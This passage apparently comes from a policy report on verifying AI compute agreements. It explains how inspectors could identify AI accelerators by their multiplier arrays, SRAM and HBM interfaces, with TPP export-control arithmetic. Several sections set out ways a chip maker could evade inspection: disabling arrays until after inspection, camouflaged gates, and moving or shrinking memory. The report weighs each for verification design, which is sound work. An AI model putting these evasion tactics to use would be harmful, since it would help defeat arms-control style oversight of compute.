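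Google compared the TPU with an 18-core Intel server processor that performed 2.6 trillion 8-bit operations per second on a 662 mm² die. The TPU's die was at most half that size, and it did at least 70 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per square millimetre. An inspector could easily find the array in a picture of the TPU's die, because it is one large square of identical units next to an equally conspicuous block of memory.

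NVIDIA's GPUs do the same job with many small units. A GPU divides its work among processor blocks, each with its own arithmetic circuits, registers and SRAM (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). Since 2017 these blocks have included tensor cores, which are small matrix-multiply arrays. A first-generation tensor core could do 64 multiply-accumulates in one clock cycle, enough to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices and add a third.

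Each tensor core in the H100 performs 512 multiply-accumulates on 16-bit numbers per clock cycle. Each processor block has four tensor cores, and the fastest version of the chip has 132 working blocks, for a total of 270,336 multiply-accumulates per cycle. At 1.83 billion cycles per second, the chip performs 989 trillion operations per second, counting each multiply and each add as one operation. The tensor cores process 8-bit numbers twice as fast.

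NVIDIA does not publish the share of the die that the tensor cores occupy, but it can be roughly estimated. The full H100 die has 144 processor blocks, which together contain about 295,000 16-bit MAC units. If each unit takes 10,000 to 20,000 transistors, they account for 3 to 6 billion of the die's 80 billion transistors, or about 4–7%. The circuits that produce nearly all of the H100's AI performance may therefore fill less than a tenth of the die. Registers, SRAM, schedulers, general-purpose arithmetic units and the connections to memory take up most of the rest. An inspector who expected an array to fill a quarter of the die, as on the first TPU, would overlook the most widely used accelerators.

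### TPP and performance density

The American export rules measure arithmetic speed as total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives two formulas:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

performance density = TPP / applicable die area in mm²

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 is there because datasheets customarily count a multiplication and an addition as separate operations. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its TPP is calculated at the one that gives the highest value, and it is summed over all the processing units on the chip. Some chips can double their advertised speed by skipping certain zeros, but TPP is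 based on the speed without this shortcut.

The applicable die area covers all logic dies made with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon and are standard in every advanced process. Dies with older, planar transistors don't count, so a maker can't lower the density by adding a large, cheap one to the package.

The thresholds form two tiers. The stricter tier is paragraph a of the control list's entry 3A090, and the looser one is paragraph b.

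| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4,800 or more | any |
| a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

An October 2023 amendment (Federal Register, 2023) introduced these two tiers, replacing an earlier set of four criteria. Without the density test, a chipmaker could avoid the 4,800 TPP threshold by dividing a large chip into smaller ones. A quarter of an H100 sold as a separate chip would have a TPP of only about 3,960, but its performance density would still be 19.

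TPP now appears in other rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case approval of exports to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It gives NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that this change could reduce the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

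In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended controls to data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies from China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for these controls at a combined TPP of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H100s. The law firm lists no changes to the thresholds in the table.

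The next table applies the formulas to five chips. The values are rounded, and the Intel row assumes a clock rate of 2.5 GHz.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Bit length | TPP | Logic area (mm²) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA B200 (accelerator, two dies) | 2,250 | 16 | 36,000 | about 1,600 | 22 |
| NVIDIA H100 (accelerator) | 989 | 16 | 15,800 | 814 | 19 |
| NVIDIA RTX 5090 (gaming GPU) | 419 | 16 | 6,700 | 750 | 8.9 |
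| Intel Emerald Rapids, 64 cores (server processor, two dies) | 164 | 16 | 2,600 | 1,520 | 1.7 |
| Apple A18 Pro (phone processor, neural unit only) | 35 | 8 | 280 | 105 | 2.7 |

The phone chip's TPP is less than a fiftieth of the H100's. Apple does not state the bit length behind its figure of 35 trillion operations per second, but even at 16 bits the TPP would be 560. The phone chip's performance density is higher than the server processor's, so performance density is of little use without a minimum TPP.

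The server processor is hard to classify because the result depends on its clock speed. Every core in Emerald Rapids has a matrix unit with 512 16-bit MAC units, which makes 32,768 in the 64-core model. At its base clock of 1.9 GHz, it has a TPP of about 1,990 and a performance density of 1.3, which puts it outside both tiers. At 2.5 GHz, it has a TPP of 2,620 and a density of 1.7, which puts it in tier b. Intel's later Xeon 6980P has 128 cores, so by the same arithmetic it reaches a TPP of 4,800 at about 2.3 GHz. Processors usually slow down under heavy matrix work, so their real speed is probably lower, but the rule uses the theoretical peak.

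TPP is also an imperfect measure of the chip area devoted to multipliers. Jouppi and colleagues cite a comparison in which an 8-bit integer multiplier took a sixth of the area of a 16-bit floating-point one. A chip built only for 8-bit integers could fit up to six times as many multipliers in the same space. TPP gives each one half the weight of a 16-bit multiplier, so the chip could score up to three times as high. The first TPU, with 8-bit units and a clock of only 700 MHz, has a TPP of about 730, which is too low to meet any of today's thresholds.

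A low TPP doesn't guarantee poor AI performance either. Ning and Wentzlaff searched for chip designs that stay within the American limits and still run language models well (*Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, 2025). Their best designs were 4% faster than a restricted chip at reading a prompt and 27% faster at producing the answer. Producing an answer depends mostly on memory speed, which TPP does not measure. When they limited architectural features as well as theoretical speed, the range of possible AI performance was up to 42 times narrower than when they limited theoretical speed alone.

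### Recognising multipliers in a layout

An inspector can find the arrays fastest from a design file. Designers draw a repeated block once and place copies of it, and the file formats that fabs use can preserve this structure. Software can then list the blocks by number of copies and total area. If the maker has flattened the file, so that it describes every shape separately, the software has to search for repeated patterns, which takes longer.

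Without the file, the inspector can look through the back of the silicon with an infrared microscope. The first TPU's array would appear as one large, even square. An H100 would show 144 similar processor blocks, but the tensor cores inside them would be hard to pick out. Repetition alone is also weak evidence, because SRAM is the most regular structure on almost any chip and a server processor has dozens of identical cores.

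To find out what a repeated block does, the inspector needs an electron microscope and must sacrifice one die. Because the block repeats, tracing a single copy is enough. A simple 8-bit multiplier has 64 small gates that multiply each bit of one number by each bit of the other, and rows of adders that sum the results. This layout is recognisable, but it varies between designs. Gorodecky proposes two new MAC units for the two-by-two array. One uses a different arithmetic structure in each row and takes 4–6% less area per unit, and the other shortens the unit's slowest path by 20%. A maker can therefore change a multiplier's appearance for ordinary commercial reasons, such as reducing its area or delay.

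Identifying the circuit by its function is safer. After tracing the wiring, the inspector can simulate the block and check whether it multiplies. Two 8-bit numbers can form only 65,536 pairs, so a computer can try them all. For 16-bit numbers there are 4.3 billion pairs, which is still manageable. Tracing the wiring without errors is harder, since the block may contain many thousands of transistors.

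The inspector can then multiply the number of MAC units in one block by the number of blocks to get a total that does not depend on the clock rate. An H100 die has about 295,000 16-bit units, while the RTX 5090 uses 87,040 and the 64-core Emerald Rapids uses 32,768. A limit of 150,000 units per package would separate the H100 from the other two. The limit would still need a correction for bit length, and designers would soon build chips right up to it.

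### Timing a matrix multiplication

If the chip works, the inspector can measure its speed directly by timing a matrix multiplication. Multiplying two *n* by *n* matrices takes 2*n*³ operations, or 8.8 trillion for *n* = 16,384. An H100 at its peak would finish in 9 milliseconds, the 64-core Emerald Rapids at 2.5 GHz in 54 milliseconds, and the neural unit of the A18 Pro in about 250 milliseconds. Dividing the number of operations by the time and multiplying by the bit length gives the TPP the chip reached in the test.

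The matrices have to be large. With *n* = 256, an H100 would need only 34 billionths of a second for the arithmetic, and starting the job would take much longer. Large matrices also keep memory from slowing the test, because the chip uses each number it reads thousands of times. Even then, an accelerator usually stays well below its theoretical peak, partly because it lowers its clock speed to limit power use.

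The inspector should also make sure that the chip did the work. To check the answer, the inspector multiplies the result by a random list of numbers and compares this with the same list multiplied by the second original matrix and then by the first. This takes a few times *n*² operations, while repeating the whole calculation would take 2*n*³. Measuring the power draw during the test helps to rule out that another machine supplied the answer.

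The January 2026 rule on exports to China already depends on functional testing. Before each shipment, an independent US laboratory must confirm the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth and memory capacity. The laboratory chooses a representative sample and must have no financial stake in the transaction. The Bureau of Industry and Security does not prescribe a method, but a timed matrix multiplication is the natural way to check TPP.

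However, the laboratory has to confirm that the chips are *no faster* than the exporter states, and a timed test is poorly suited to that. A fast result proves that the hardware is fast, but a slow result can come from a low clock, poor software or switched-off arrays as well as from a small number of multipliers. The laboratory can reduce this doubt when the chip is a well-known product with published specifications. An inspector under an agreement might face an unfamiliar chip that runs only with its maker's software, and would then have to rely on software from the party under suspicion to run the test.

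### Gaming GPUs, phones and mining chips

Gaming GPUs are the most serious source of false positives for this sign, because NVIDIA puts tensor cores in them too. Games use these cores to sharpen images and generate extra frames. The American rule exempts chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, but only if their TPP is below 4,800, so the RTX 5090, with a TPP of 6,700, doesn't qualify.

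NVIDIA has designed products to comply with this limit. According to Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst*, the October 2023 rules seemed to cover the RTX 4090, then the fastest gaming card. Its TPP was about 5,290. *Nvidia swerves Chinese sanctions* reports that NVIDIA responded with the RTX 4090D, designed to fall just under the limit. It uses 114 of the die's processor blocks instead of the RTX 4090's 128, which lowers the TPP to about 4,710.

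Other circuits can help to tell a gaming GPU from an accelerator. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that desktop GPUs contain ray-tracing cores, which calculate how light falls on objects in an image. The H100 has none, but some data-centre GPUs do, so finding these cores does not prove that a chip is a gaming GPU. Ning and Wentzlaff suggest that policymakers could define architectural limits that let a chip run games well but make it inherently poor at AI. An agreement could adopt such limits for future gaming GPUs, but it would still have to deal with the many cards already in use.

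Phone processors are far more numerous but easier to exclude. Many have matrix-multiply arrays, but these are small enough for a minimum size to rule them out. At an assumed clock of 2 GHz, the A18 Pro's neural unit would need about 9,000 MAC units to reach its stated speed, a few percent of the number in the H100.

FPGAs have long contained multipliers for processing radio and video signals. AMD's Virtex UltraScale+ VU13P has 12,288 of them, arranged in columns with configurable logic in between. At their top clock rate, they have a combined TPP of about 590. Some newer FPGAs have blocks made for AI arithmetic and come closer to the thresholds, and the American rule lists this class of chip by name.

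In a low-magnification image, the hundreds of identical hash circuits on a Bitcoin-mining chip could be mistaken for an array of multipliers. Each circuit computes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, using additions, bit shifts and simple logical steps but no multiplications. An inspector who traced one circuit under higher magnification would find adders but not the grid of gates that a multiplier needs. Mining chips also have very little SRAM.

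With a minimum size, this sign wrongly flags few types of chip other than gaming GPUs and the largest server processors. Using die area would wrongly flag many more.

### What a maker loses by breaking up or replacing the arrays

Chip makers can start scattering the arrays across the die with little penalty, because GPUs already do this. The H100's 576 tensor cores sit in 144 separate blocks, and the chip competes well with TPUs that have a few large arrays. Makers can therefore avoid a single conspicuous square, which is one sign of an AI accelerator, with almost no penalty.

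Splitting the arrays into smaller pieces uses more energy per multiplication, because each number read from memory serves fewer multiplications. In the earlier illustration, a 16-by-16 grid used 1.6 times the energy of the arithmetic alone, and a 4-by-4 grid used 3.5 times. If power and cooling limit the chip, moving from the larger grid to the smaller one loses about 54% of the computing, and moving to single MAC units loses 85%. These figures depend on the assumed energy of a read, which is lower for small memories close to the multipliers. The smaller pieces are still multipliers, so an inspector who traces one and counts the copies will still find them.

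A maker could also leave the arrays out and rely on general-purpose vector units, which apply one instruction to a list of numbers at a time. The H100's vector units perform 134 trillion 16-bit operations per second, while its tensor cores, which are its matrix-multiply arrays, perform 989 trillion. Without tensor cores, an H100 would lose 86% of its 16-bit speed. It would lose 93% of its 8-bit speed, because the vector units, unlike the tensor cores, are no faster with 8-bit numbers.

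Redesigning the chip would recover some of the lost performance. Removing the tensor cores frees too little space to help much, but a maker could shrink other parts of the die to fit more vector units. Even with twice as many vector units, the loss for 16-bit work would still be 73%, so the state would need almost four times as many wafers for the same amount of computing.

The loss is smaller when arithmetic is not the bottleneck. Producing text with 16-bit weights takes about one operation per byte of weights for each user. An H100 reads 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its HBM. Its vector units could keep up with that rate for about 40 simultaneous users, and its tensor cores could do so for about 295. An operator who can fill the chip with 295 users loses the full 86% without tensor cores. But the chip must also store each user's text in its memory, and if very long texts leave room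 for only 40 users, as they may, the tensor cores would add almost nothing.

Memory bandwidth already limited four of the six neural networks that Jouppi and colleagues ran on the first TPU. To reach full speed, the array had to perform about 1,350 multiply-accumulates for every byte of weights read from memory, and most of the networks performed far fewer.

Arithmetic usually matters much more for training, which processes large batches of text at once. The disguise loss for matrix-multiply arrays is therefore high, probably above 70%, if an agreement aims mainly to prevent the training of large networks. But it can be close to zero for a state that only wants to run existing networks on long texts.

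### Arrays switched off at sale

Instead of leaving the arrays out, a maker could build them and disable them until after the inspection. The chip would lose no computing performance once they were back on, so the tactic's success depends on whether the inspector would notice.

NVIDIA already sells chips with most of their matrix speed disabled. The H20, designed for China under the American limits, uses the same die as the H100 but performs only 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That gives it a TPP of 2,370 and a performance density of 2.9, just outside both tiers. The RTX 5090 D, a gaming card for China, has as many working processor blocks as the ordinary RTX 5090, but NVIDIA limits its AI speed to a TPP of about 4,750. An inspector who counted multipliers on the wafer could not distinguish either chip from its faster counterpart, although both would run slower in a timed test.

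NVIDIA's attempt to limit cryptocurrency mining shows how badly a reversible limit can fail. In early 2021 miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers could not get them. In February NVIDIA released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that recognised the calculation for mining Ethereum and halved its speed. NVIDIA said that the chip, its firmware and the driver checked one another to keep the limit in place. In March NVIDIA accidentally published a test driver that lifted the limit. Over the following year, writers of mining software recovered more and more of the lost speed, and in May 2022 the company NiceHash announced that it had restored full speed on most of the limited cards.

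NVIDIA's limiter had to detect one calculation and leave the rest of the card at full speed, which is harder than disabling a circuit. Many owners also earned money by defeating it. For both reasons, it is a weak guide to how long a better-designed limit would last. But NVIDIA wanted its limit to hold, whereas a maker cheating an inspector wants the limit removed and has the design files, firmware and keys.

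Makers can disable circuits more permanently by blowing fuses, tiny links on the die that a strong current destroys. But an inspector would still have to confirm that the fuse cuts off the array and that no second path turns it back on. Around the end of 2010, for example, owners of AMD's Radeon HD 6950 found that they could switch on its disabled arithmetic units by loading the firmware of a more expensive card.

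An agreement can avoid having to determine which arrays work by counting every array on the die. This overstates capacity even when the maker is honest, because makers also switch off defective blocks. For an H100 with 132 of 144 blocks working, the count would be 9% too high. For an H20 it would be several times too high, and NVIDIA could fairly object if it had disabled the arrays permanently. The inspector could accept a lower count if the maker discloses the design and shows that the change is permanent.

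### Camouflaged gates

Chip designers have developed camouflage to stop competitors from copying their circuits. A camouflaged gate looks the same under a microscope whichever of several logical functions it performs. For example, some of its metal contacts may be real and others dummies. An inspector who traces the wiring cannot tell what the circuit computes.

This protection takes a lot of area and power. A much-studied camouflaged cell, which can act as any of three common gates, takes about four times the area and 5.5 times the power of the simplest of them. If the MAC units fill 5% of a die and the maker camouflages all of their gates this way, the die grows by 15%, and each wafer provides about 13% less computing. The added power reduces computing more. If the MAC units normally use half of the chip's power, the total rises to 3.25 times its old level, and a chip that can't exceed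 its previous power limit loses about 69% of its computing.

Camouflaging only one gate in twenty would reduce the power-related loss to about 10% and might still frustrate an inspector who has only images. Researchers with a working chip can often deduce the hidden gates by feeding in chosen inputs and comparing the outputs, although multipliers are among the hardest circuits for this method.

Camouflage hides a gate's function but not its position, so the inspector would still see hundreds of thousands of copies of the same unexplained block, each with the wiring of an arithmetic circuit. An agreement could require the maker to explain any grid of these blocks above a certain size, and could treat the grid as an array of multipliers until the maker did.

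## Measuring the on-chip memory

An inspector who finds a matrix-multiply array, or an unexplained grid that could be one, can next look at the SRAM around it. SRAM is easier to find than the array. Each cell stores one bit, usually in six transistors, and designers pack identical cells edge to edge in rectangular blocks. In an infrared image from the back of the die, the large blocks look uniform, while ordinary logic looks irregular.

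The area of the blocks and the size of a cell give the capacity. On TSMC's 5 nm process the densest cell takes up 0.021 µm². The first chip from Groq, an American accelerator company, had 230 megabytes of SRAM, which is 1.84 billion bits. With cells of that size, it would need

1.84 billion × 0.021 µm² = 38.6 million µm², or about 39 mm².

The cells also need circuits that select a row and read or write its bits. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) estimates a density, including these circuits, equivalent to about 4.2 megabytes per mm², which raises the area to 55 mm². Groq actually used an older 14 nm process with much larger cells, so its memory took up several times that area.

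Very fast memory needs still more room. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) reports that SRAM fills half of the Cerebras wafer-sized chip, or about 23,000 mm². At 4.2 megabytes per mm², that area would hold 96 gigabytes, but the chip has only 44, probably because Cerebras divides the memory among 900,000 small cores, each with about 49 kilobytes and its own circuits for reading it. An estimate from area alone is therefore closer to an upper limit.

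An inspector with an electron microscope can measure the on-chip memory by counting the cells in one block and multiplying by the number of blocks. LaPedus's *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* describes a TSMC memory block of 4,096 by 145 cells, or about 594,000 bits. A chip with 500 megabytes would need about 6,700 such blocks. The total will be somewhat above the advertised capacity, because makers add spare cells and extra bits for correcting errors.

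### Why the cells have nearly stopped shrinking

Logic circuits kept shrinking partly because designers built them with fewer fins, the raised strips of silicon that form a transistor. The densest SRAM cells already had one fin per transistor, so they could not shrink this way. A cell must also hold its bit while its neighbours switch, and random differences between transistors make this harder as the transistors get smaller. Even a tiny failure rate is too high in a memory with billions of cells.

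According to WikiChip Fuse, the memory cell in TSMC's main 3 nm process is the same size as in its 5 nm process. At 2 nm, TSMC reports a density of 38.1 megabits per mm² with the cell still at 0.021 µm², so the higher density came from the surrounding circuits. IEEE Spectrum (2025) reports the same density and cell size for Intel's 18A process.

Transistor density differs widely between these processes, but SRAM density is similar enough that an inspector can use one rough figure for all of them. It also means that memory takes up a growing share of the die on newer processes. In WikiChip Fuse's example of a hypothetical chip with 10 billion transistors, 40% of them in SRAM, the memory occupies 17.6% of the area at 16 nm, 22.5% at 5 nm and nearly 30% at 3 nm.

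Companies that rely on SRAM suffer most. Cerebras put 18 gigabytes of SRAM on its first wafer-sized chip and 40 on its second, but only 44 on its third, although the number of logic transistors grew by about half. Its newest system, the CS-4 of August 2026, uses a faster-running version of the third chip.

### Weights on the die

Accelerator designers use SRAM in two ways. Groq, Cerebras and Graphcore made it the main memory, so that the chip can read a network's weights from the die itself. Most others keep the weights in HBM and use SRAM to hold the numbers the arrays need next.

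Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, report that NVIDIA paid Groq $20 billion to license its designs and hire most of its staff. Groq's second chip never reached the market because its links to other chips were too slow. NVIDIA says the third, which it sells as the Groq 3 LPU (language processing unit), went into full production by August 2026. The chip has 500 megabytes of SRAM on a die near the reticle limit. NVIDIA lists the SRAM's bandwidth as 150 terabytes per second, compared with 22 for the HBM on its current Rubin GPU.

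This speed takes a lot of silicon. NVIDIA puts 256 LPUs in a rack, about four wafers' worth, and together they hold 128 gigabytes. One Rubin GPU package holds 288 gigabytes in its HBM. NVIDIA therefore uses the two chips together, with the GPUs reading the prompt and keeping each user's text in HBM while the LPUs multiply by the fixed weights that make up most of the network. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) reports that a rack produces 11,000 word fragments per second on a network of 31 billion weights.

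Specialists have disagreed about whether such chips have a future. In January, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) called designs that rely only on SRAM insufficient because language models quickly outgrew the memory on the die. Xie and colleagues were also sceptical until the Groq deal. They point out that customers pay much more for fast answers and that OpenAI has ordered 750 megawatts of computing from Cerebras. Limited memory is still a problem, as NVIDIA's decision to pair LPUs with GPUs confirms, but it no longer keeps these chips out of data centres.

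They also matter for an agreement because they avoid two places inspectors might watch. Patel and colleagues note that the LPU needs neither HBM nor advanced packaging, and that Samsung makes it, so its production doesn't compete with NVIDIA's GPUs for TSMC's wafers. Inspectors who tracked only HBM stacks and the plants that attach them would miss it. They could still identify it by its multipliers, which perform 1,200 trillion 8-bit operations per second and give it a TPP of 9,600, twice the American threshold of 4,800.

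### Memory as a staging area

The largest single pool of SRAM on NVIDIA's HBM-based accelerators is the shared second-level cache. Chips and Cheese's *Nvidia’s B200* lists its size as 40 megabytes on the A100, 50 on the H100 and 126 on the two-die B200.

Google's current TPUs differ from each other by more than that, so an inspector can't expect one typical amount even from a single designer. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* lists 128 megabytes of SRAM on the TPU 8t, which Google designed for training, and 384 megabytes on the TPU 8i, which runs trained networks. Relative to its peak arithmetic speed, the 8i has nearly four times as much SRAM as the 8t. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* says Google sized the 8i's SRAM to hold the text of users' conversations.

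### Other chips with as much SRAM

The next table compares accelerators with their lookalikes. The memory figures include the larger caches and main on-chip memories but not registers or first-level caches. Some die areas are approximate. Broadcom does not publish the die area of its Tomahawk 5 switch chip, but the chip is a single die, so its area cannot exceed the reticle limit.

| Chip | SRAM (MB) | Logic area (mm²) | MB per mm² |
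|---|---|---|---|
| Graphcore GC200 (accelerator) | 900 | 823 | 1.1 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 (accelerator) | 44,000 | 46,225 | 0.95 |
| AMD EPYC 9684X (server processor with stacked cache) | 1,152 | about 1,620 | 0.7 |
| Groq 3 LPU (accelerator) | 500 | about 800 | 0.6 |
| IBM Telum II (mainframe processor) | 360 | 600 | 0.6 |
| Apple A18 Pro (phone processor) | 44 | 105 | 0.4 |
| Intel Emerald Rapids (server processor) | 320 | 1,520 | 0.2 |
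| Broadcom Tomahawk 5 (network switch) | 165 | at most 858 | at least 0.2 |
| NVIDIA RTX 5090 (gaming GPU) | 96 | 750 | 0.13 |
| NVIDIA B200 (accelerator) | 126 | about 1,600 | 0.08 |
| NVIDIA H100 (accelerator) | 50 | 814 | 0.06 |

The accelerators are at the top and bottom of the range, with the lookalikes mostly in between. A minimum of 0.5 megabytes per mm² would catch Groq, Cerebras and Graphcore, but it would also flag the AMD and IBM processors and miss every NVIDIA GPU. Lowering the minimum enough to catch the H100 would flag everything in the table.

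The test still fails when the small memories are included. Each working processor block on the H100 has about half a megabyte of registers and local memory, or about 66 megabytes across the chip. That raises the total to about 116 megabytes, or 0.14 megabytes per mm², which is still a third of the phone processor's figure.

Other chips use SRAM for different reasons. A server processor accesses a large external memory in an unpredictable order, and a big cache reduces the time it spends waiting. AMD's EPYC 9684X has twelve compute chiplets, each with 32 megabytes of third-level cache on the die and another 64 on a second die stacked on top. A switch uses SRAM to store packets that arrive faster than the outgoing link can send them. A phone processor uses it to read external memory less often, which saves battery power.

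### What the memory is next to

An inspector can learn more from where the memory sits than from how much there is. xpu.pub describes Groq's chips as having vertical stripes of memory and matrix units side by side. Cerebras and Graphcore give each small core its own memory. On an EPYC chiplet, by contrast, the shared cache forms one large area between two rows of cores.

Designers spread the memory out for speed, since many small blocks can all deliver data at once. The Groq 3 LPU can read its entire SRAM in 3.3 microseconds. If each of the 96 cores in the EPYC 9684X read 32 bytes of third-level cache per cycle at 3.5 GHz, together they would read about 11 terabytes per second and take more than 100 microseconds to read the whole cache. The two chips have a similar amount of memory per square millimetre, but the accelerator has far more circuits for reading it, and an inspector can see those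 circuits between the blocks of cells.

Spread-out memory alone isn't enough to identify an accelerator, because Intel's server processors also divide their third-level cache into slices, one near each core. The inspector has to check whether the memory is next to dense grids of multipliers or general-purpose cores, which requires finding the multipliers first.

NVIDIA's GPUs combine both arrangements. Each processor block has local memory beside its tensor cores, and the second-level cache sits in large separate areas. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* finds two such areas on each Rubin die in NVIDIA's schematic. Gaming GPUs have the same arrangement, so placement doesn't help distinguish them from AI GPUs, which was also the hardest distinction to make in the search for multipliers. Placement is most useful for separating SRAM-based accelerators from server processors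 and switches.

### Moving the memory to another die

A maker could move most of the SRAM from the compute die to a second die stacked on top, as AMD does with its server cache. One wafer would then carry compute dies with little memory around their arrays, and another would carry dies that are almost entirely SRAM. Such dies are unusual for a logic fab, but AMD's cache dies look much the same.

Because SRAM cells have shrunk so little, the memory die can use an older process with only a small penalty in area. AMD made the EPYC 9684X's cache dies at 7 nm and its compute dies at 5 nm. TSMC's densest 7 nm cell takes up 0.027 µm², only 29% more than the 5 nm one. If SRAM fills half of a design, moving it to 7 nm wafers frees half of each 5 nm wafer for arithmetic. Under an agreement that limited only the most advanced wafers, this could nearly double the maker's output, so the disguise loss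 would be negative.

The main drawback is the limited bandwidth between the dies. AMD's stacked cache delivers about 2.5 terabytes per second through a die of 36 mm². The same density of connections over 800 mm² would carry about 55 terabytes per second, roughly a third of what the Groq 3 LPU gets from SRAM on its own die. This limit matters a great deal for an SRAM-based accelerator and very little for one that keeps its weights in HBM.

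Stacking will also become more common for commercial reasons. Patel and colleagues expect NVIDIA's LP40 to have DRAM, the type normally used for external memory, bonded to the logic die, though Xie and colleagues describe the added layers as SRAM. ServeTheHome dates the LP40 to 2028. Cerebras announced stacked DRAM for its CS-6 system in *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026). Once such products are on sale, a stacked memory die will be weak evidence of concealment.

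### Making the memory smaller

The simpler way to disguise an HBM-based accelerator is to leave out much of the shared cache. The penalty depends on how much more data the chip must then fetch from HBM, which can be estimated for a large matrix multiplication.

Suppose the chip keeps a *t* × *t* block of the result in SRAM. At each step it reads *t* numbers from each input matrix and performs *t*² multiply-accumulates, or 2*t*² operations. At two bytes per number, it reads 4*t* bytes, so it performs *t*/2 operations per byte. Each number in the block is a running total that takes four bytes, so the block occupies 4*t*² bytes. Cutting the memory to a quarter therefore halves *t* and doubles the bytes read per operation.

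The table applies this to an H100, which performs 989 trillion operations per second and reads 3.35 terabytes per second from HBM.

| SRAM for the block (MB) | *t* | HBM traffic needed at full speed (TB/s) | Speed the arrays can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3,536 | 0.56 | 100% |
| 12.5 | 1,768 | 1.1 | 100% |
| 3.1 | 884 | 2.2 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 442 | 4.5 | 75% |

In this idealised case, the maker could remove 94% of the cache without slowing the arrays. Memory traffic would quadruple, but HBM could still supply it. If reading HBM takes 4 picojoules per bit, the extra traffic would use about 54 watts, or 8% of the H100's 700-watt limit. Real programs would lose more, because they reuse data less efficiently and keep intermediate results in the cache. Even so, the disguise loss is probably small for training.

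It is smaller still for producing text, which depends mostly on the speed of external memory, as *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025) also concludes. A 50-megabyte cache can hold only 1/4,000 of a 200-gigabyte network.

The local memory beside the tensor cores is harder to shrink because it handles far more traffic than the shared cache. NVIDIA has been enlarging it. SemiAnalysis reports that the part available to programmers grew from 228 kibibytes per processor block in Blackwell to as much as 328 in Rubin.

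The disguise loss can be much larger for an SRAM-based accelerator. A network with 100 billion one-byte weights needs at least 200 Groq 3 LPUs. With half the SRAM on each chip, it would need at least 400, a disguise loss of about 50% if the freed area went unused. The maker could use that area for more multipliers, but they would help little because the network would no longer fit on 200 chips.

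## Identifying the external memory interface

Most large data-centre accelerators rely on HBM, while a minority of chips keep their weights in SRAM. The HBM stacks are added later, so an inspector at the fab can't see them but can look for the contacts and circuits that will connect to them.

### How HBM connects to a logic die

Each HBM stack has a base die at the bottom that passes data in and out. The stack sits beside the logic die on a silicon interposer, a thin slab whose fine wires connect the two.

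HBM is fast because it has so many of these wires. *The Future of Memory* (2025) lists 1,024 pins for a stack of HBM3E, the generation in most recent accelerators, and 288 for a module of ordinary server memory. A circuit board has room for far fewer wires than an interposer. *Beyond Host-Side Control* (Yogananda and Li, 2026) reports that the newer HBM4 has 2,048 data wires per stack, each carrying 8 billion bits per second. That comes to 2,048 gigabytes per second.

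Every wire to a memory stack needs a contact on the logic die and a circuit to drive it. Yogananda and Li give the dimensions of the interface for one HBM4 stack as 8 mm along the edge of the die and 2.5 mm deep, or 20 mm². The data contacts alone average about 100 per mm², and the interface also needs contacts for power, clock signals and commands. Designers place the interface at the edge to keep the wires to the stack short.

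*MemExplorer* (Wu, Cao et al., 2026) allows more room, with about 11 mm of die edge for an HBM3E stack and 15 mm for HBM4. These figures probably include the full width of the stack, which is wider than its interface. According to the paper, designers typically give two edges of the die to memory and keep the others for links to other chips. The reticle limit caps each edge at 33 mm, enough for three HBM3E stacks or two HBM4 stacks. Real products fit this estimate. The H100 has three stacks on each side, and each of the two dies in NVIDIA's Rubin has four HBM4 stacks. A larger interposer would not make room for more stacks, because it adds no edge to the die.

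On a bare die, the inspector would look for identical strips along two opposite edges. Each strip is a row of repeated blocks, because an HBM3 stack has 16 independent channels and an HBM4 stack has 32. A photograph in AnandTech's *Hot Chips 2016* (2016) of NVIDIA's GP100, an early GPU with HBM, appears to show the interfaces along the top and bottom of the die. AnandTech remarked on how little space they took up. Four HBM4 interfaces would cover about 80 mm², a tenth of an 800 mm² die.

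The inspector can examine the contacts with an optical microscope and the circuits beneath them with an infrared one. The contacts are easier to interpret because JEDEC, the industry's standards body, publishes the contact layout of the memory stacks so that chip designers can buy from any memory maker. The logic die's contacts usually follow a similar order so that the wires between the two don't cross.

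### A smaller and less distinctive interface

This pattern may not last. In August 2026 NVIDIA announced NVHBM, a type of HBM that puts the memory controller, which schedules reads and writes, in the base die of the stack. Standard HBM leaves the controller on the processor. NVIDIA plans to use the technology in future GPUs, and Amazon's chip division, Annapurna Labs, is the first outside partner. NVIDIA says the new interface and its supporting circuits take up to 67% less area than those for standard HBM4E, the next generation of HBM. ServeTheHome describes a similar plan at Samsung.

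Yogananda and Li estimate that a narrow link with faster wires would need 61% less edge, or about 3 mm per stack. *Beyond Capacity* (2026) assumes even faster wires and puts the edge needed at roughly 1.6 mm.

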